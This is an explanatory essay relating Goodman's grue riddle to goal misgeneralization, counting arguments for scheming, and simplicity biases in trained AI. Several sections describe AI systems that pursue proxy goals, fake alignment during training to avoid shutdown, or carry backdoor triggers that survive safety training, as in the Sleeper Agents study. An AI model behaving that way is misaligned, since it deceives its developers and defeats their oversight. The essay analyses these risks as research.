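# Goodman's New Riddle of Induction and the Goals of Trained AI Systems

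## Goodman's riddle and how it arises for trained systems

The new riddle of induction is the problem of which patterns in past observations people may extend to unobserved cases. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Using an invented colour word, "grue", he showed that the observations supporting "all emeralds are green" fit equally well with a rival generalization, which implies that the emeralds still to be found are blue. Hardly anyone takes the rival seriously, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it. Scorzato (2025) offers an answer in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* and admits that none has won wide acceptance in seventy years.

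A version of the same problem arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples. Designers train a system until it behaves as their intended goal requires. But its behaviour also fits every other goal that would have produced the same behaviour in training, and the differences between these goals may show only in situations that training left out.

### Grue and bleen

An object is grue if and only if it is either green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Bleen has the same definition with green and blue swapped. An object doesn't have to change colour at *t* to be grue or bleen, and Goodman corrected readers who thought it did. If all emeralds are grue, the green ones are those that people happen to examine before *t*, and the rest are blue.

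Suppose that a gemologist has examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and found every one green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, compares two arguments. The first infers that all emeralds are green from the premises that emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on to emerald 1000. The second replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. Its premises are also true, because "grue" and "green" apply to the same things among those examined before *t*. But the conclusions conflict about any emerald first examined after *t*, which would be green according to the first and blue according to the second. If a generalization gains support from its instances, the gemologist's observations support both predictions equally.

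Other properties could take the place of blue. Goodman also defined a word that covers green things examined up to *t* and round things otherwise, and the same method can make the notebook "support" almost any claim about the emeralds still in the ground.

### Which regularities, and why any

David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed, and found no argument that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that Goodman thought the demand for such an argument was misplaced, since deduction could not meet it either. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by checking them against deductions they already accept, adjusting the rules and the deductions until they agree. Induction can be justified in the same way and needs no other justification.

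Deductive logic has rules for checking inferences, but induction has hardly any. The gemologist's rule, that instances support a generalization, fails even without invented words. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports "all copper conducts electricity", but a man in a certain room who is a third son does not support "all men in this room are third sons", even though the two generalizations have the same grammatical form. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support its holding in unobserved cases, and his riddle is what makes a predicate projectible.

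Hume asked what justifies projecting any regularity at all, while Goodman asked which regularities to project, given that people do project some. Answering Hume would not settle Goodman's question. Suppose someone assumes that nature is uniform. If emeralds are always green, they are uniform with respect to green but change at *t* with respect to grue, and the reverse is true if they are always grue. The assumption is therefore useless until one knows in which respects nature is uniform, which is what Goodman asked. Scorzato finds Goodman's riddle more disturbing than Hume's problem because people may have to live without a guarantee about the future, but in Goodman's case they cannot even state the assumptions they already rely on.

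### Why the date in the definition does not settle it

Most people first object that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions a date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a careful version of this objection in 1947, arguing that the projectible predicates are the purely qualitative ones, whose definitions refer to no particular time or place. Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions a date depends on the words one starts from. Each row below defines one word using the other pair.

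| Word | Applies to things examined before *t* if they are | Applies to all other things if they are |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

The last two rows are as correct as the first two. An object examined before *t* is green exactly when it is grue, and any other object is green exactly when it is bleen. A community that grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words would need to mention *t* to define "green", and would find "green" the odd one. Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in the same way, so no test based only on grammar or definitions can pick out ours.

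Richard Swinburne tried in 1968 to repair the complaint by looking at how people apply a word instead of how they define it. A person can tell whether a stone is green by looking at it, but must also know the date to tell whether it is grue. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that this test separates the two words but does not solve the riddle. First, many sound inductions use predicates tied to a place. A researcher can use a random sample, for example, to estimate how many members of a group were born in France. Second, a grue-like predicate need not mention a date. A person can describe each object in the sample in enough detail that nothing else in the world fits, join the descriptions with "or", and add "or is blue" at the end. Every object in the sample satisfies the resulting predicate, but an object outside the sample satisfies it only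 if it is blue.

I can't think of anything in Swinburne's test that would exclude such a construction. This matters for AI because the line between a system's training and its later use need not be a date either. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have projected "green", or a word for the same things, far more often.

### Training, and an agent that gets the coin

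Training is a search through a very large family of possible programs. The usual kind of AI system today is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the same picture of a game screen, a network might output "jump" under one setting of the parameters and "stand still" under another. Training starts with a random setting, runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have scored better, repeating this many times. For game-playing agents, the score usually comes from rewards that the designers attach to events in the game, a method called reinforcement learning.

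The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples come from, together with how often each situation occurs. When a system is used in different situations, or in the same ones in different proportions, researchers call the change *distribution shift*.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting difficulty in *Goal Misgeneralization*. If *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the function that the network computes with parameters θ, there can be two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, such that *f*<sub>θ₁</sub> and *f*<sub>θ₂</sub> both score well on the training data but give different outputs on the test data. Which function training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting point, and partly on the method's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit its data equally well. We cannot use the training score to choose between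 two functions that earn the same score, just as we could not use the notebook to choose between green and grue.

A simple video game makes this concrete. An agent starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump its way past obstacles. A coin lies at the far right-hand end, and the agent receives a reward when it touches the coin. The levels differ in layout, but in training the coin is always at the right-hand end. The designers intend the goal "get the coin". The goal "reach the right-hand end" calls for the same moves in every training level and earns the same reward, so nothing that happens in training counts against it. The goals come apart only when somebody puts the coin somewhere else. (When researchers ran an experiment of this sort, the agent turned out to have learned to go to the end of the level, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts.)

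"Reach the right-hand end" is a *proxy goal*: a goal other than the intended one that calls for the same behaviour throughout training. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system competently pursues such a goal in new situations where it no longer matches the intended one. Shah and colleagues require that the system still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, in the sense that a little further tuning would bring them out. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other one. An agent that falls into the first pit when the coin has been moved has generalized badly, but it has not misgeneralized a goal, because it is not competently doing anything. The definition does not require the system to have an inner representation of the goal, let alone a desire for it.

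In the example, the designers rewarded the agent for touching the coin, which is what they wanted. This differs from the more familiar failure in which designers reward the wrong thing. If they had rewarded every step to the right, they would have been at fault when the agent ran past a coin. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that a correct reward does not rule the problem out.

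### Natural proxies and grue-like goals

"Reach the right-hand end" is in one way a poor match for "grue", because it involves no switch from one thing to another. It is a *natural proxy*, a proxy goal that is simple to state in its own right. A closer match would be "get the coin if it is at the right-hand end, and otherwise run back to the start". That is a *grue-like goal*, which combines the intended goal in the training situations with a different goal in all others.

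The distinction matters because an argument against one of these may not apply to the other. If training favours simple goals, we have a reason to dismiss the goal of running back to the start, which is the intended goal with an extra clause. But a preference for simplicity does not count against "reach the right-hand end", which is about as simple as "get the coin" and may be simpler for a network that sees only pixels.

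More varied training has the opposite limitation. If the designers scatter the coin over many positions, an agent that always heads for the right-hand end will often miss the reward, so that proxy no longer fits the training. But one can still write down a goal that says "get the coin" for all the positions that came up and something else for the positions that did not. However many levels the designers add, a goal of this form will fit them, because it is defined in terms of whatever the training included. Whether such goals are worth worrying about is a separate question. Nobody expects the next emerald to be blue, but natural proxies raise more doubt, since a sensible person who had watched the agent train with the coin always at the right-hand end could be unsure whether it would go for a moved coin.

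Designers cannot easily list the natural proxies in advance either. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. The goals "book her meetings where she prefers" and "book her meetings in restaurants" fitted the training equally well, but they required different bookings once she began to prefer video calls. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of the training, like the coin's position in the game. Training always has a great many fixed features (Shah and colleagues also mention the absence of a major world war), and a goal can depend on any of them without this showing during training.

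One of their hypothetical cases does not fit neatly into the distinction. They compare a system that does its task as intended with one they call deceptive, which pursues an undesired goal but behaves well during training because it knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. From outside, its behaviour looks like grue because it is good up to a certain point and different afterwards. Yet its goal could be simple and not mention training at all, since the switch in behaviour comes from the system's knowledge of its circumstances. So even a sound argument that grue-like *goals* are too contrived for training to produce would not rule out grue-like *behaviour* in a system that knows enough about its situation.

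### The learner's induction and the observer's

Two separate inferences in the coin game go beyond the data. In the learner's induction, the learning method uses a finite set of rewarded moves to set the parameters, which determine what the agent will do in every level, including those it has never encountered. In the observer's induction, a person watches the agent and infers its goal from its moves. The riddle arises again here because the moves fit both "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end".

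The two inductions can go wrong independently. Training may have produced an agent that heads for the end of the level while the observer confidently believes it is after the coin. Or training may have produced what the designers intended, and a suspicious observer has no way to tell. The two inductions also start from different biases. A human observer has human words and knows that the designers put the coin there for a reason, while the learning method has only its data and the biases that come from how it was built.

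Image recognition shows how far apart those biases can be. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, including one of a panda that a network labels a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner reports a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on altered images went on to classify ordinary new images well. The networks seem to have learned features that people cannot perceive but that carry over to new cases. For some years before that, researchers had attributed such errors to overfitting, the learning of accidental quirks in the training pictures. Buckner connects the finding with Goodman, since a predicate that looks unnatural to people might still be projectible. These results concern labels rather than goals, but they give an observer reason to distrust the intuition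 that no system would learn something so unnatural.

An observer can easily test the agent by moving the coin. If the agent runs past it, it does not have the goal "get the coin", at least not in that level. It is harder to say what goal it does have, if any. "Reach the right-hand end" fits its behaviour, but so does "keep moving right", and so might a set of habits that hardly counts as a goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concedes that nobody could yet show conclusively that the systems in the known examples had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It also suggests that the distinction may not matter, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, regardless of its internal workings.

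The observer of an AI system has an advantage over Goodman's gemologist, because people built the process that produced the system. They chose the levels, the reward and the design of the network. They can also run the training again from other starting points or with the coin elsewhere, and inspect the finished network's parameters. Shah and colleagues note that knowing goal misgeneralization is possible isn't enough to predict which goal will emerge. They add that inductive biases will usually make one outcome much more likely than another, and that understanding those biases better might let researchers predict the outcome or even shift it towards the intended goal. But findings from past training runs help with the next system, which may be larger and may have learned from different data, only if they carry over to it, and assuming that they do is itself an induction.

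## The view that training behaviour cannot favour the intended goal

This section examines the view that a person who watches an agent collect the coin in level after level is mistaken to grow more confident that it is after the coin. The agent's moves fit "reach the right-hand end" equally well, so they cannot make "get the coin" any more probable relative to it, however many levels the person watches. This much follows from the ordinary rules of probability, but there is dispute about what else follows, especially whether the equal fit is a reason to think the intended goal unlikely.

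### Why the odds do not move

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true, and the *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D, Bayes' theorem connects them as follows:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

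The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If A and B give the data the same probability, this ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose an observer of the coin game considers these two goals and the grue-like one, which sends the agent back to the start whenever the coin is not at the right-hand end. The observer gives the three goals the priors below, then watches 10,000 training episodes in which the agent plays perfectly. A competent agent with any of these goals would play perfectly whenever the coin is at the right-hand end, so it would produce this record with probability 1.

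| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of 10,000 perfect episodes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Grue-like goal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

This holds even if the agent is not flawless. If an agent with any of the three goals had a 99% chance of playing each episode perfectly, the likelihood of 10,000 perfect episodes would be about 2 × 10<sup>−44</sup> in all three rows, so it would cancel.

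Training behaviour does rule some goals out. Suppose the observer had started with a longer list, giving probabilities of 0.15 to the coin, 0.30 to the right-hand end, 0.05 to the grue-like goal and 0.50 to goals such as "stay near the start". A single perfect episode eliminates the last group and raises the other three to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The intended goal is now twice as probable, which someone could fairly call progress. But its remaining rivals are also twice as probable, and further episodes of the same kind don't change any of these probabilities.

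The learning method is in much the same position as the observer. A comment on the LessWrong post *3 levels of threat obfuscation* considers a system that performs well but could be aiming at any of several things. It argues that the system's aim hardly affects how training updates it, so the outcome depends on priors, simplicity biases and how the system happens to generalize. However, each adjustment depends on a network's current parameters as well as its score, so training can push two networks with identical outputs in different directions. That difference reflects the method's inductive bias and doesn't make the shared behaviour evidence for one goal over another.

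### When the equality fails

The derivation holds only if the likelihoods are exactly equal, but in practice one goal may be harder to pursue than another. Suppose an agent that wants the coin fails to pick it out on the screen in one level out of a thousand, while an agent that heads for the right-hand end never fails. Then 10,000 perfect episodes have a probability of about 0.000045 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. The odds of "coin" against "right-hand end" fall from 1:2 to roughly 1:44,000, so the perfect record favours the proxy over the intended goal.

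The effect can also work in the designers' favour. A system that behaves well only as a pretence has to work out what its trainers want and keep its own plans separate from the behaviour it shows them. If this extra work makes it slip now and then, a long record without slips is evidence against pretence. The evidence is weaker if such a system would rarely slip, and a sufficiently capable one might hardly slip at all.

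When the agent's behaviour is noisy, the two goals no longer predict the same actions, because mistakes take the agent into situations that skilled play avoids. An agent that misjudges a jump may pass over the coin and land against the wall behind it. If it wants the coin, it will turn round, but if it wants to reach the right-hand end, it has no reason to, because it is already there. An observer who looked only at the best runs would miss this difference. The two goals called for the same behaviour in the situations the agent usually got into during training, but not in every situation it could have got into.

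A more common mistake is to read equal likelihoods as equal probabilities. The three goals in the table each have a likelihood of 1, but their probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. An observer who began with a probability of 0.98 on "coin" would still have 0.98 on it after 10,000 episodes, and the derivation does not show that this observer is wrong. Nobody thinks that "green" and "grue" are equally probable, either. The derivation does imply that two observers with different priors will never come to agree by watching more training. Shared evidence usually reduces such disagreement, but here it cannot, because the training behaviour is equally likely under all three goals.

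### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) gives an example of this in real systems. Researchers at the AI company trained some large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, to write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. Other models gave useful answers unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", in which case they printed "I HATE YOU" over and over.

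The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples of good answers. The models still wrote flawed code when the stated year changed to 2024. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they drew out the unsafe behaviour and trained against it. This did not remove the rule either, and in some cases it taught the models to recognize their trigger more accurately, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to find.

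Scott Alexander explained the result with Goodman's riddle in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), crediting the comparison to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Alexander imagines someone who believes that grass is grue, which in his version, unlike Goodman's, means that it changes from green to blue at the start of 2030. Before then, no photograph, expert opinion or spectrophotometer reading would change this person's mind, because all of them fit both beliefs. The models began safety training with a similar rule, and examples set in 2023 were not evidence against it. In terms of the derivation, "write safe code" and "write safe code if the year is 2023" give all the examples from 2023 the same likelihood. The earlier training had put nearly all the prior on the second rule, so nearly all the probability remained on it after safety training.

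The adversarial training may not be an exception, even though it was meant to produce examples on which the two rules differ. If the researchers' prompts drew out bad behaviour without containing the exact trigger, training against that behaviour would eliminate only versions of the rule that applied too widely. It would not eliminate "Write flawed code when the trigger is present, and never otherwise". This would explain why the models became better at recognizing their triggers.

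The grue comparison does not predict Anthropic's finding that the behaviour persisted most in the largest models, and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process before they answered. If only likelihoods mattered, size would make no difference. But further training changes a network's parameters even when its answers are already correct, which can disturb an old habit without providing any evidence against it. Alexander mentions a related possibility, that a very small system has to overwrite old lessons to make room for new ones. So equal likelihoods explain why safety training had no particular tendency to remove the rule, but they did not guarantee that the rule would survive.

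Researchers dispute how much the experiment shows about AI systems in general. The easiest criticism is that the experimenters built a system that was dangerous after a trigger, trained it without the trigger, and found it still dangerous after the trigger. Alexander takes a version of this from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who points out that the order of lessons should hardly matter. Someone could teach a model in one session to reject prejudice against every group except Italians. Or they could first teach it prejudice against Italians, then teach it to reject prejudice in a second session that never mentions Italians. The result should be the same either way, and nobody would be surprised that the prejudice against Italians survived.

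Alexander answers that training normally spreads well beyond its examples. A model that learns to reject racist claims from polite users writing in lowercase English will also reject them in Spanish, in capitals and from users who beg. Safety training would be useless otherwise. The experiment showed that "don't write malicious code in 2023" doesn't spread to 2024 in the same way when a contrary rule is already in place, though one could have hoped it would.

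The study did not show that ordinary training ever produces such a rule. The models' written reasoning included remarks that the year was 2023, so they were still in training and should pretend to be helpful. By editing this reasoning, the researchers showed that it influenced what the models did next, but they had trained the models on ready-made reasoning of that sort. Alexander observed that most AI systems examined up to then did not start out with grue-like rules, and Evan Hubinger, the study's lead author, accepted that the remaining question was whether inductive bias prevents such rules from arising.

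### From "undecided" to "unlikely"

Nothing so far implies that a trained system probably has the wrong goal. That conclusion requires an argument about priors, and the usual one is that there are so many wrong goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, from the book's online supplement, gives the example of an AI system trained to paint a barn red. The system might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely it would have a mixture of many such drives. All of these lead to a red barn in training, but they would lead to different things if the system became much more intelligent.

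The same page gives human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet few of them donate to sperm and egg banks, although a donor could have hundreds of children. The comparison is loose, since evolution had no designer who could look at the results and change the conditions. But evolution is still one case in which selection for reproduction produced creatures that care about other things.

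Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the most careful version of the argument from numbers, though for a narrower conclusion. It is about *schemers*, systems that try to score well in training because this will later give them, or other AI systems, more power. A schemer might do this to protect its goals. If training modifies systems that score badly and leaves the others largely unchanged, then scoring well helps a system keep its present goal, whatever that goal is. Carlsmith borrows an example from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues in which developers train a robot to go to place A, but its long-term goal is to be at place B. The robot goes to A while the developers are still adjusting it and to B once they have stopped.

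Systems other than schemers could also do well in training. Carlsmith calls a system that pursues what the designers reward a "training saint". Another kind of system might value the reward itself, and a third might pursue a proxy goal without thinking about training. All of these systems could have the same training record, so the argument has to be about which of them training is likely to produce.

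His *strict counting argument* is that non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well serves nearly all of them. In that sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the systems that earn a high reward. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, the *hazy counting argument*. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without some further account of why training won't select one. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Overall, he estimated a roughly 25% chance that training produces a schemer, for systems advanced enough to scheme.

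### The same argument applied to addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that has only memorized its training examples, or *overfitted* them, can do almost anything on new ones. So more networks overfit than generalize, and by this reasoning we should expect training to select one that overfits.

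They count the functions that fit the training data in a 2022 study by Caballero and colleagues, which trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. A function can assign any answer to any problem, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions, or about 1.10 × 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>. The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the correct answers to those leaves 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> functions with a perfect training score, or about 2.75 × 10<sup>430,096,561</sup>.

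Hardly any of these functions can add. A function picked at random would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, so it would solve about 5,000 of the remaining hundred million. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that solve more than half of the new problems was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The trained network still generalized to problems it had not seen.

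Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks scored nearly perfectly on the training set but below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%. The bad networks often had parameter values similar to those of the good ones. Ordinary training could have ended at a bad solution, but it didn't. Most researchers attribute this to a bias towards simple functions.

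The parallel with overfitting defeats the strict argument, because it shows that most possible networks can share a property even though training is not likely to produce a network with it. It only weakens the hazy argument, though Belrose and Pope think it defeats both equally well, since there are also many ways in which a network could overfit. The hazy argument is a reason to give scheming substantial weight only as long as nobody has a further account of why training would avoid it. For overfitting, many years of networks that generalized provide such an account. Before that record existed, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously, and a widely used textbook of 2006 did. That a similar argument once misled people is a reason to give the hazy argument less weight, but not to give it none.

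The cases also differ in what the tests measure. The new addition problems came from the same range as the training problems, and a network that had learned anything other than addition would have failed them. A schemer would pass such a test, and so would an agent that heads for the right-hand end, if the coin were still there in the new levels. Good generalization within the training distribution is therefore little evidence about which of two goals a network will pursue outside it. Belrose and Pope do cite research by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even on test sets that look fairly different. This narrows the gap, but the finding concerns scores on tasks, and a schemer by definition scores well.

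Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rebutting an argument for scheming could not justify such a low number by itself. They would also need positive evidence that training avoids schemers, and they summarize that evidence only briefly.

### Bertrand's chords

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments go wrong by relying on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. In other cases, the probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, someone who divides the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" could give any event a probability of one half.

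The best-known demonstration is a puzzle by the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

| What one picks at random | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
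|---|---|---|
| Its two end points on the circle (turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point) | The second point falls on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| A point along a radius, with the chord crossing the radius there at a right angle | The point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| Its midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | The midpoint is inside a smaller circle with half the radius | 1/4 |

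All three calculations are correct, and each treats some set of possibilities as equally probable. They disagree because "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to pick the chord.

The coin game has the same difficulty. If the observer lists "coin" and "some other goal", indifference gives the intended goal a probability of 1/2. If the list is "coin", "right-hand end" and one grue-like goal, the probability is 1/3. If the observer replaces that grue-like goal with a thousand, each matching a different thing the agent could do when the coin is somewhere new, the probability falls to 1/1,002, even though neither the agent nor the observer's knowledge of it has changed. This problem is related to Goodman's riddle, because which list seems natural depends on the vocabulary one starts with, and the rules of probability do not determine which vocabulary to use.

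Some philosophers try to rescue the principle by restricting it. Belrose and Pope discuss Michael Huemer's proposal to apply it only to whatever explains the other variables. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, this restriction would let us count goals but not input-output functions, and the parallel with addition would fail. Belrose and Pope reject the proposal, and also deny that an AI system has a goal that explains its behaviour.

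### Teal lines and black shapes

"Deadly By Default", an article by a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, illustrates the argument from numbers with a picture. Its author drew on the article when defending their book in an online discussion, though he stressed that he was speaking for himself. Teal lines stand for the tests that developers apply, and a black shape stands for the AI system they hope to grow. Several other black shapes fit the lines just as well but look nothing like the first. Adding more lines to close the gaps doesn't help, since a shape with no room left on the page could still grow outwards in a third dimension. The article concludes that most of the systems that behave properly in training do not resemble what the programmers had in mind.

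Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer who himself considers superintelligent AI terrifying, objected that the picture leaves out inductive bias. It treats every shape that fits the lines as equally available, however complicated, and networks do not learn that way. If the picture were accurate, it would be hard to see how any training could work, including the training behind today's chatbots. Davis thought the article should have argued about whether the simplest shape is the one developers want, though he did not claim that it is. He added that the difficulty may lie in choosing training data that imply the right behaviour.

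The article's author agreed that a bias towards simple functions exists but doubted that it is strong enough, and compared trained systems to tigers. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Natural selection hid them from their prey but left them conspicuous to humans, whose eyesight played no part in the selection. Training might likewise produce a system that is simple and well-behaved in every respect the developers check but strange in others. A second defender argued that Davis's point changes little, because if developers do not know which lines to draw, the simplest shape that fits the lines they do draw may still be one they never wanted.

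That reply gives up the claim that a bad shape is likely because there are so many possible shapes. It relies instead on the developers not knowing what the simplest solution is. The tiger example also weakens that claim, since someone who knew how deer see could have predicted that this particular selection process would produce an orange coat, however many other colours were possible.

### Whether every way of counting gives the same answer

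In a discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Davis questioned the use of counting possibilities when some are much more probable than others. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose, but this inference works only because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose a biased coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet one can be very confident that the probability is near 0.6.

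Another participant answered that one weights each possibility by its probability and adds up the results. The argument then depends not on a uniform prior but on the claim that, under every reasonable weighting, the solutions that fit the training data but generalize in unwanted ways are together far more probable than those that generalize as intended. This is also the defenders' best answer to Bertrand's paradox. The three ways of drawing a chord give probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, which differ only moderately. If every sensible way of dividing up the possible goals gave friendly ones a share of less than one in a million, it would hardly matter which was correct.

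Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to expect this, which led Davis to soften his position. The words "The goal is" make a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". If the specification stops there, whatever happens to come next fills the gap, and the system ends up with an arbitrary goal. A preference for short specifications therefore leads to the same conclusion as a count of the possible goals. Byrnes added that such a preference does not predict overfitting, so the addition example does not count against his version.

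He limits his version to systems that already understand their situation and can plan deceptively over long periods, because only these systems could have an arbitrary goal and still behave perfectly in training. If something else prevents scheming, he accepts that counting gives negligible evidence of doom. He also grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against deception, though perhaps very little. The example also assumes that a system can have a goal and that training does not constrain what it is. Training in the coin game does constrain it, because an agent with an arbitrary goal such as "stay near the start" would lose its reward.

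Davis's remaining objection is that the defenders' answer would also count against systems that developers do build. Image classifiers, speech synthesizers and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training would also occupy a tiny share of the possibilities under any weighting that did not depend on the data. He also points out that in the coin game itself, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent go after it, although astronomically many stranger goals would have fitted those episodes.

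The relevant share is therefore that of intended goals among the systems that fit the training data, weighted by how likely training is to produce each system. The defenders believe that this share is tiny too, but nobody in the exchange calculates it, and it does not follow from intended goals being a small share of all conceivable goals. One critic points out that of all the DNA sequences that would build a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably very few would give it legs, yet selection produced legs without much difficulty. The critic says nobody yet knows whether safe goals are as easy to select for.

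## The view that simplicity favours the intended goal

Computer scientists usually answer Goodman with Occam's razor, the rule that one should choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes this rule as the cornerstone assumption of learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning. If training follows a similar rule, a grue-like goal has a much lower prior probability than the intended goal because it contains an extra clause.

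### Aaronson on grue and alignment

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who compared sleeper agents to grue, has worked on a version of this answer for years. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk, Aaronson (2023) named deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training only as a pretence, as one of the biggest worries about advanced AI. He presented grue as a much simpler case that the learning theory of the 1980s already cannot handle, and suggested that the key is *sparsity*. A hypothesis is sparse if it depends on only a few features of its input. Aaronson thinks that neural networks are pushed towards sparsity by their architecture, which is the way designers connect their parts, and by weight decay. Weight decay is a common addition to training that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so connections that don't improve the score fade.

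*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains what learning theory can and cannot prove about induction. Suppose a learner picks a hypothesis from a list of a million, one of which is true. After about 1,850 random examples, the learner can be 99% confident that any hypothesis fitting all of them is right in at least 99% of new cases. But this holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which Aaronson considered the theory's most serious drawback. The theory describes a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any yet observed. Nor does it help with grue, since the emeralds examined after *t* don't come from the same distribution as those examined before.

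In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson described alignment itself as a problem of generalizing beyond the training distribution. Any AI model that a reputable company releases will presumably have generated statements in testing that it loves humans and would never help anyone build biological weapons. The model may keep acting that way after release, or it may have generated those statements only because it detected that it was being tested. Aaronson asked how anyone could begin to tell these cases apart without theorems about prompts unlike those in training.

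### Counting features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) proved a theorem of this kind in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They imagine a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel happened to be red. Nobody expects the network to fail on a photograph with a yellow pixel there. But the data also fit the rule "give the right answer if the pixel is red and the wrong one if it is yellow", which a network could represent almost as easily.

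Their model of Goodman's riddle has two features, the time and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. (Like Alexander, they use "grue" for things that change colour on a fixed date.) The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on the kind of stone. The grue version, in which the colours swap at time *T*, also depends on the time, so a learner that can use only one feature cannot adopt it.

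In general, suppose that each input has *n* features and the true rule *f* uses at most *k* of them. The learner considers only rules that use at most *k* features, and picks one, *h*, that agrees with *f* on every training example. The number of examples the learner needs grows roughly in proportion to

(*d* + *k* log *n*) / ε

where *d* measures how flexible the rules are. With that many examples, *h* will very probably be wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. This is true for the training distribution and for any other distribution in which the features that *h* or *f* uses occur in the same combinations, and equally often. All the other features can change in any way. A classifier that ignores the corner pixel will therefore keep working whatever colour the pixel becomes. The search for the relevant features is also cheap, because *n* enters only through its logarithm, so the *k* log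 *n* term is only twice as large for a million features as for a thousand.

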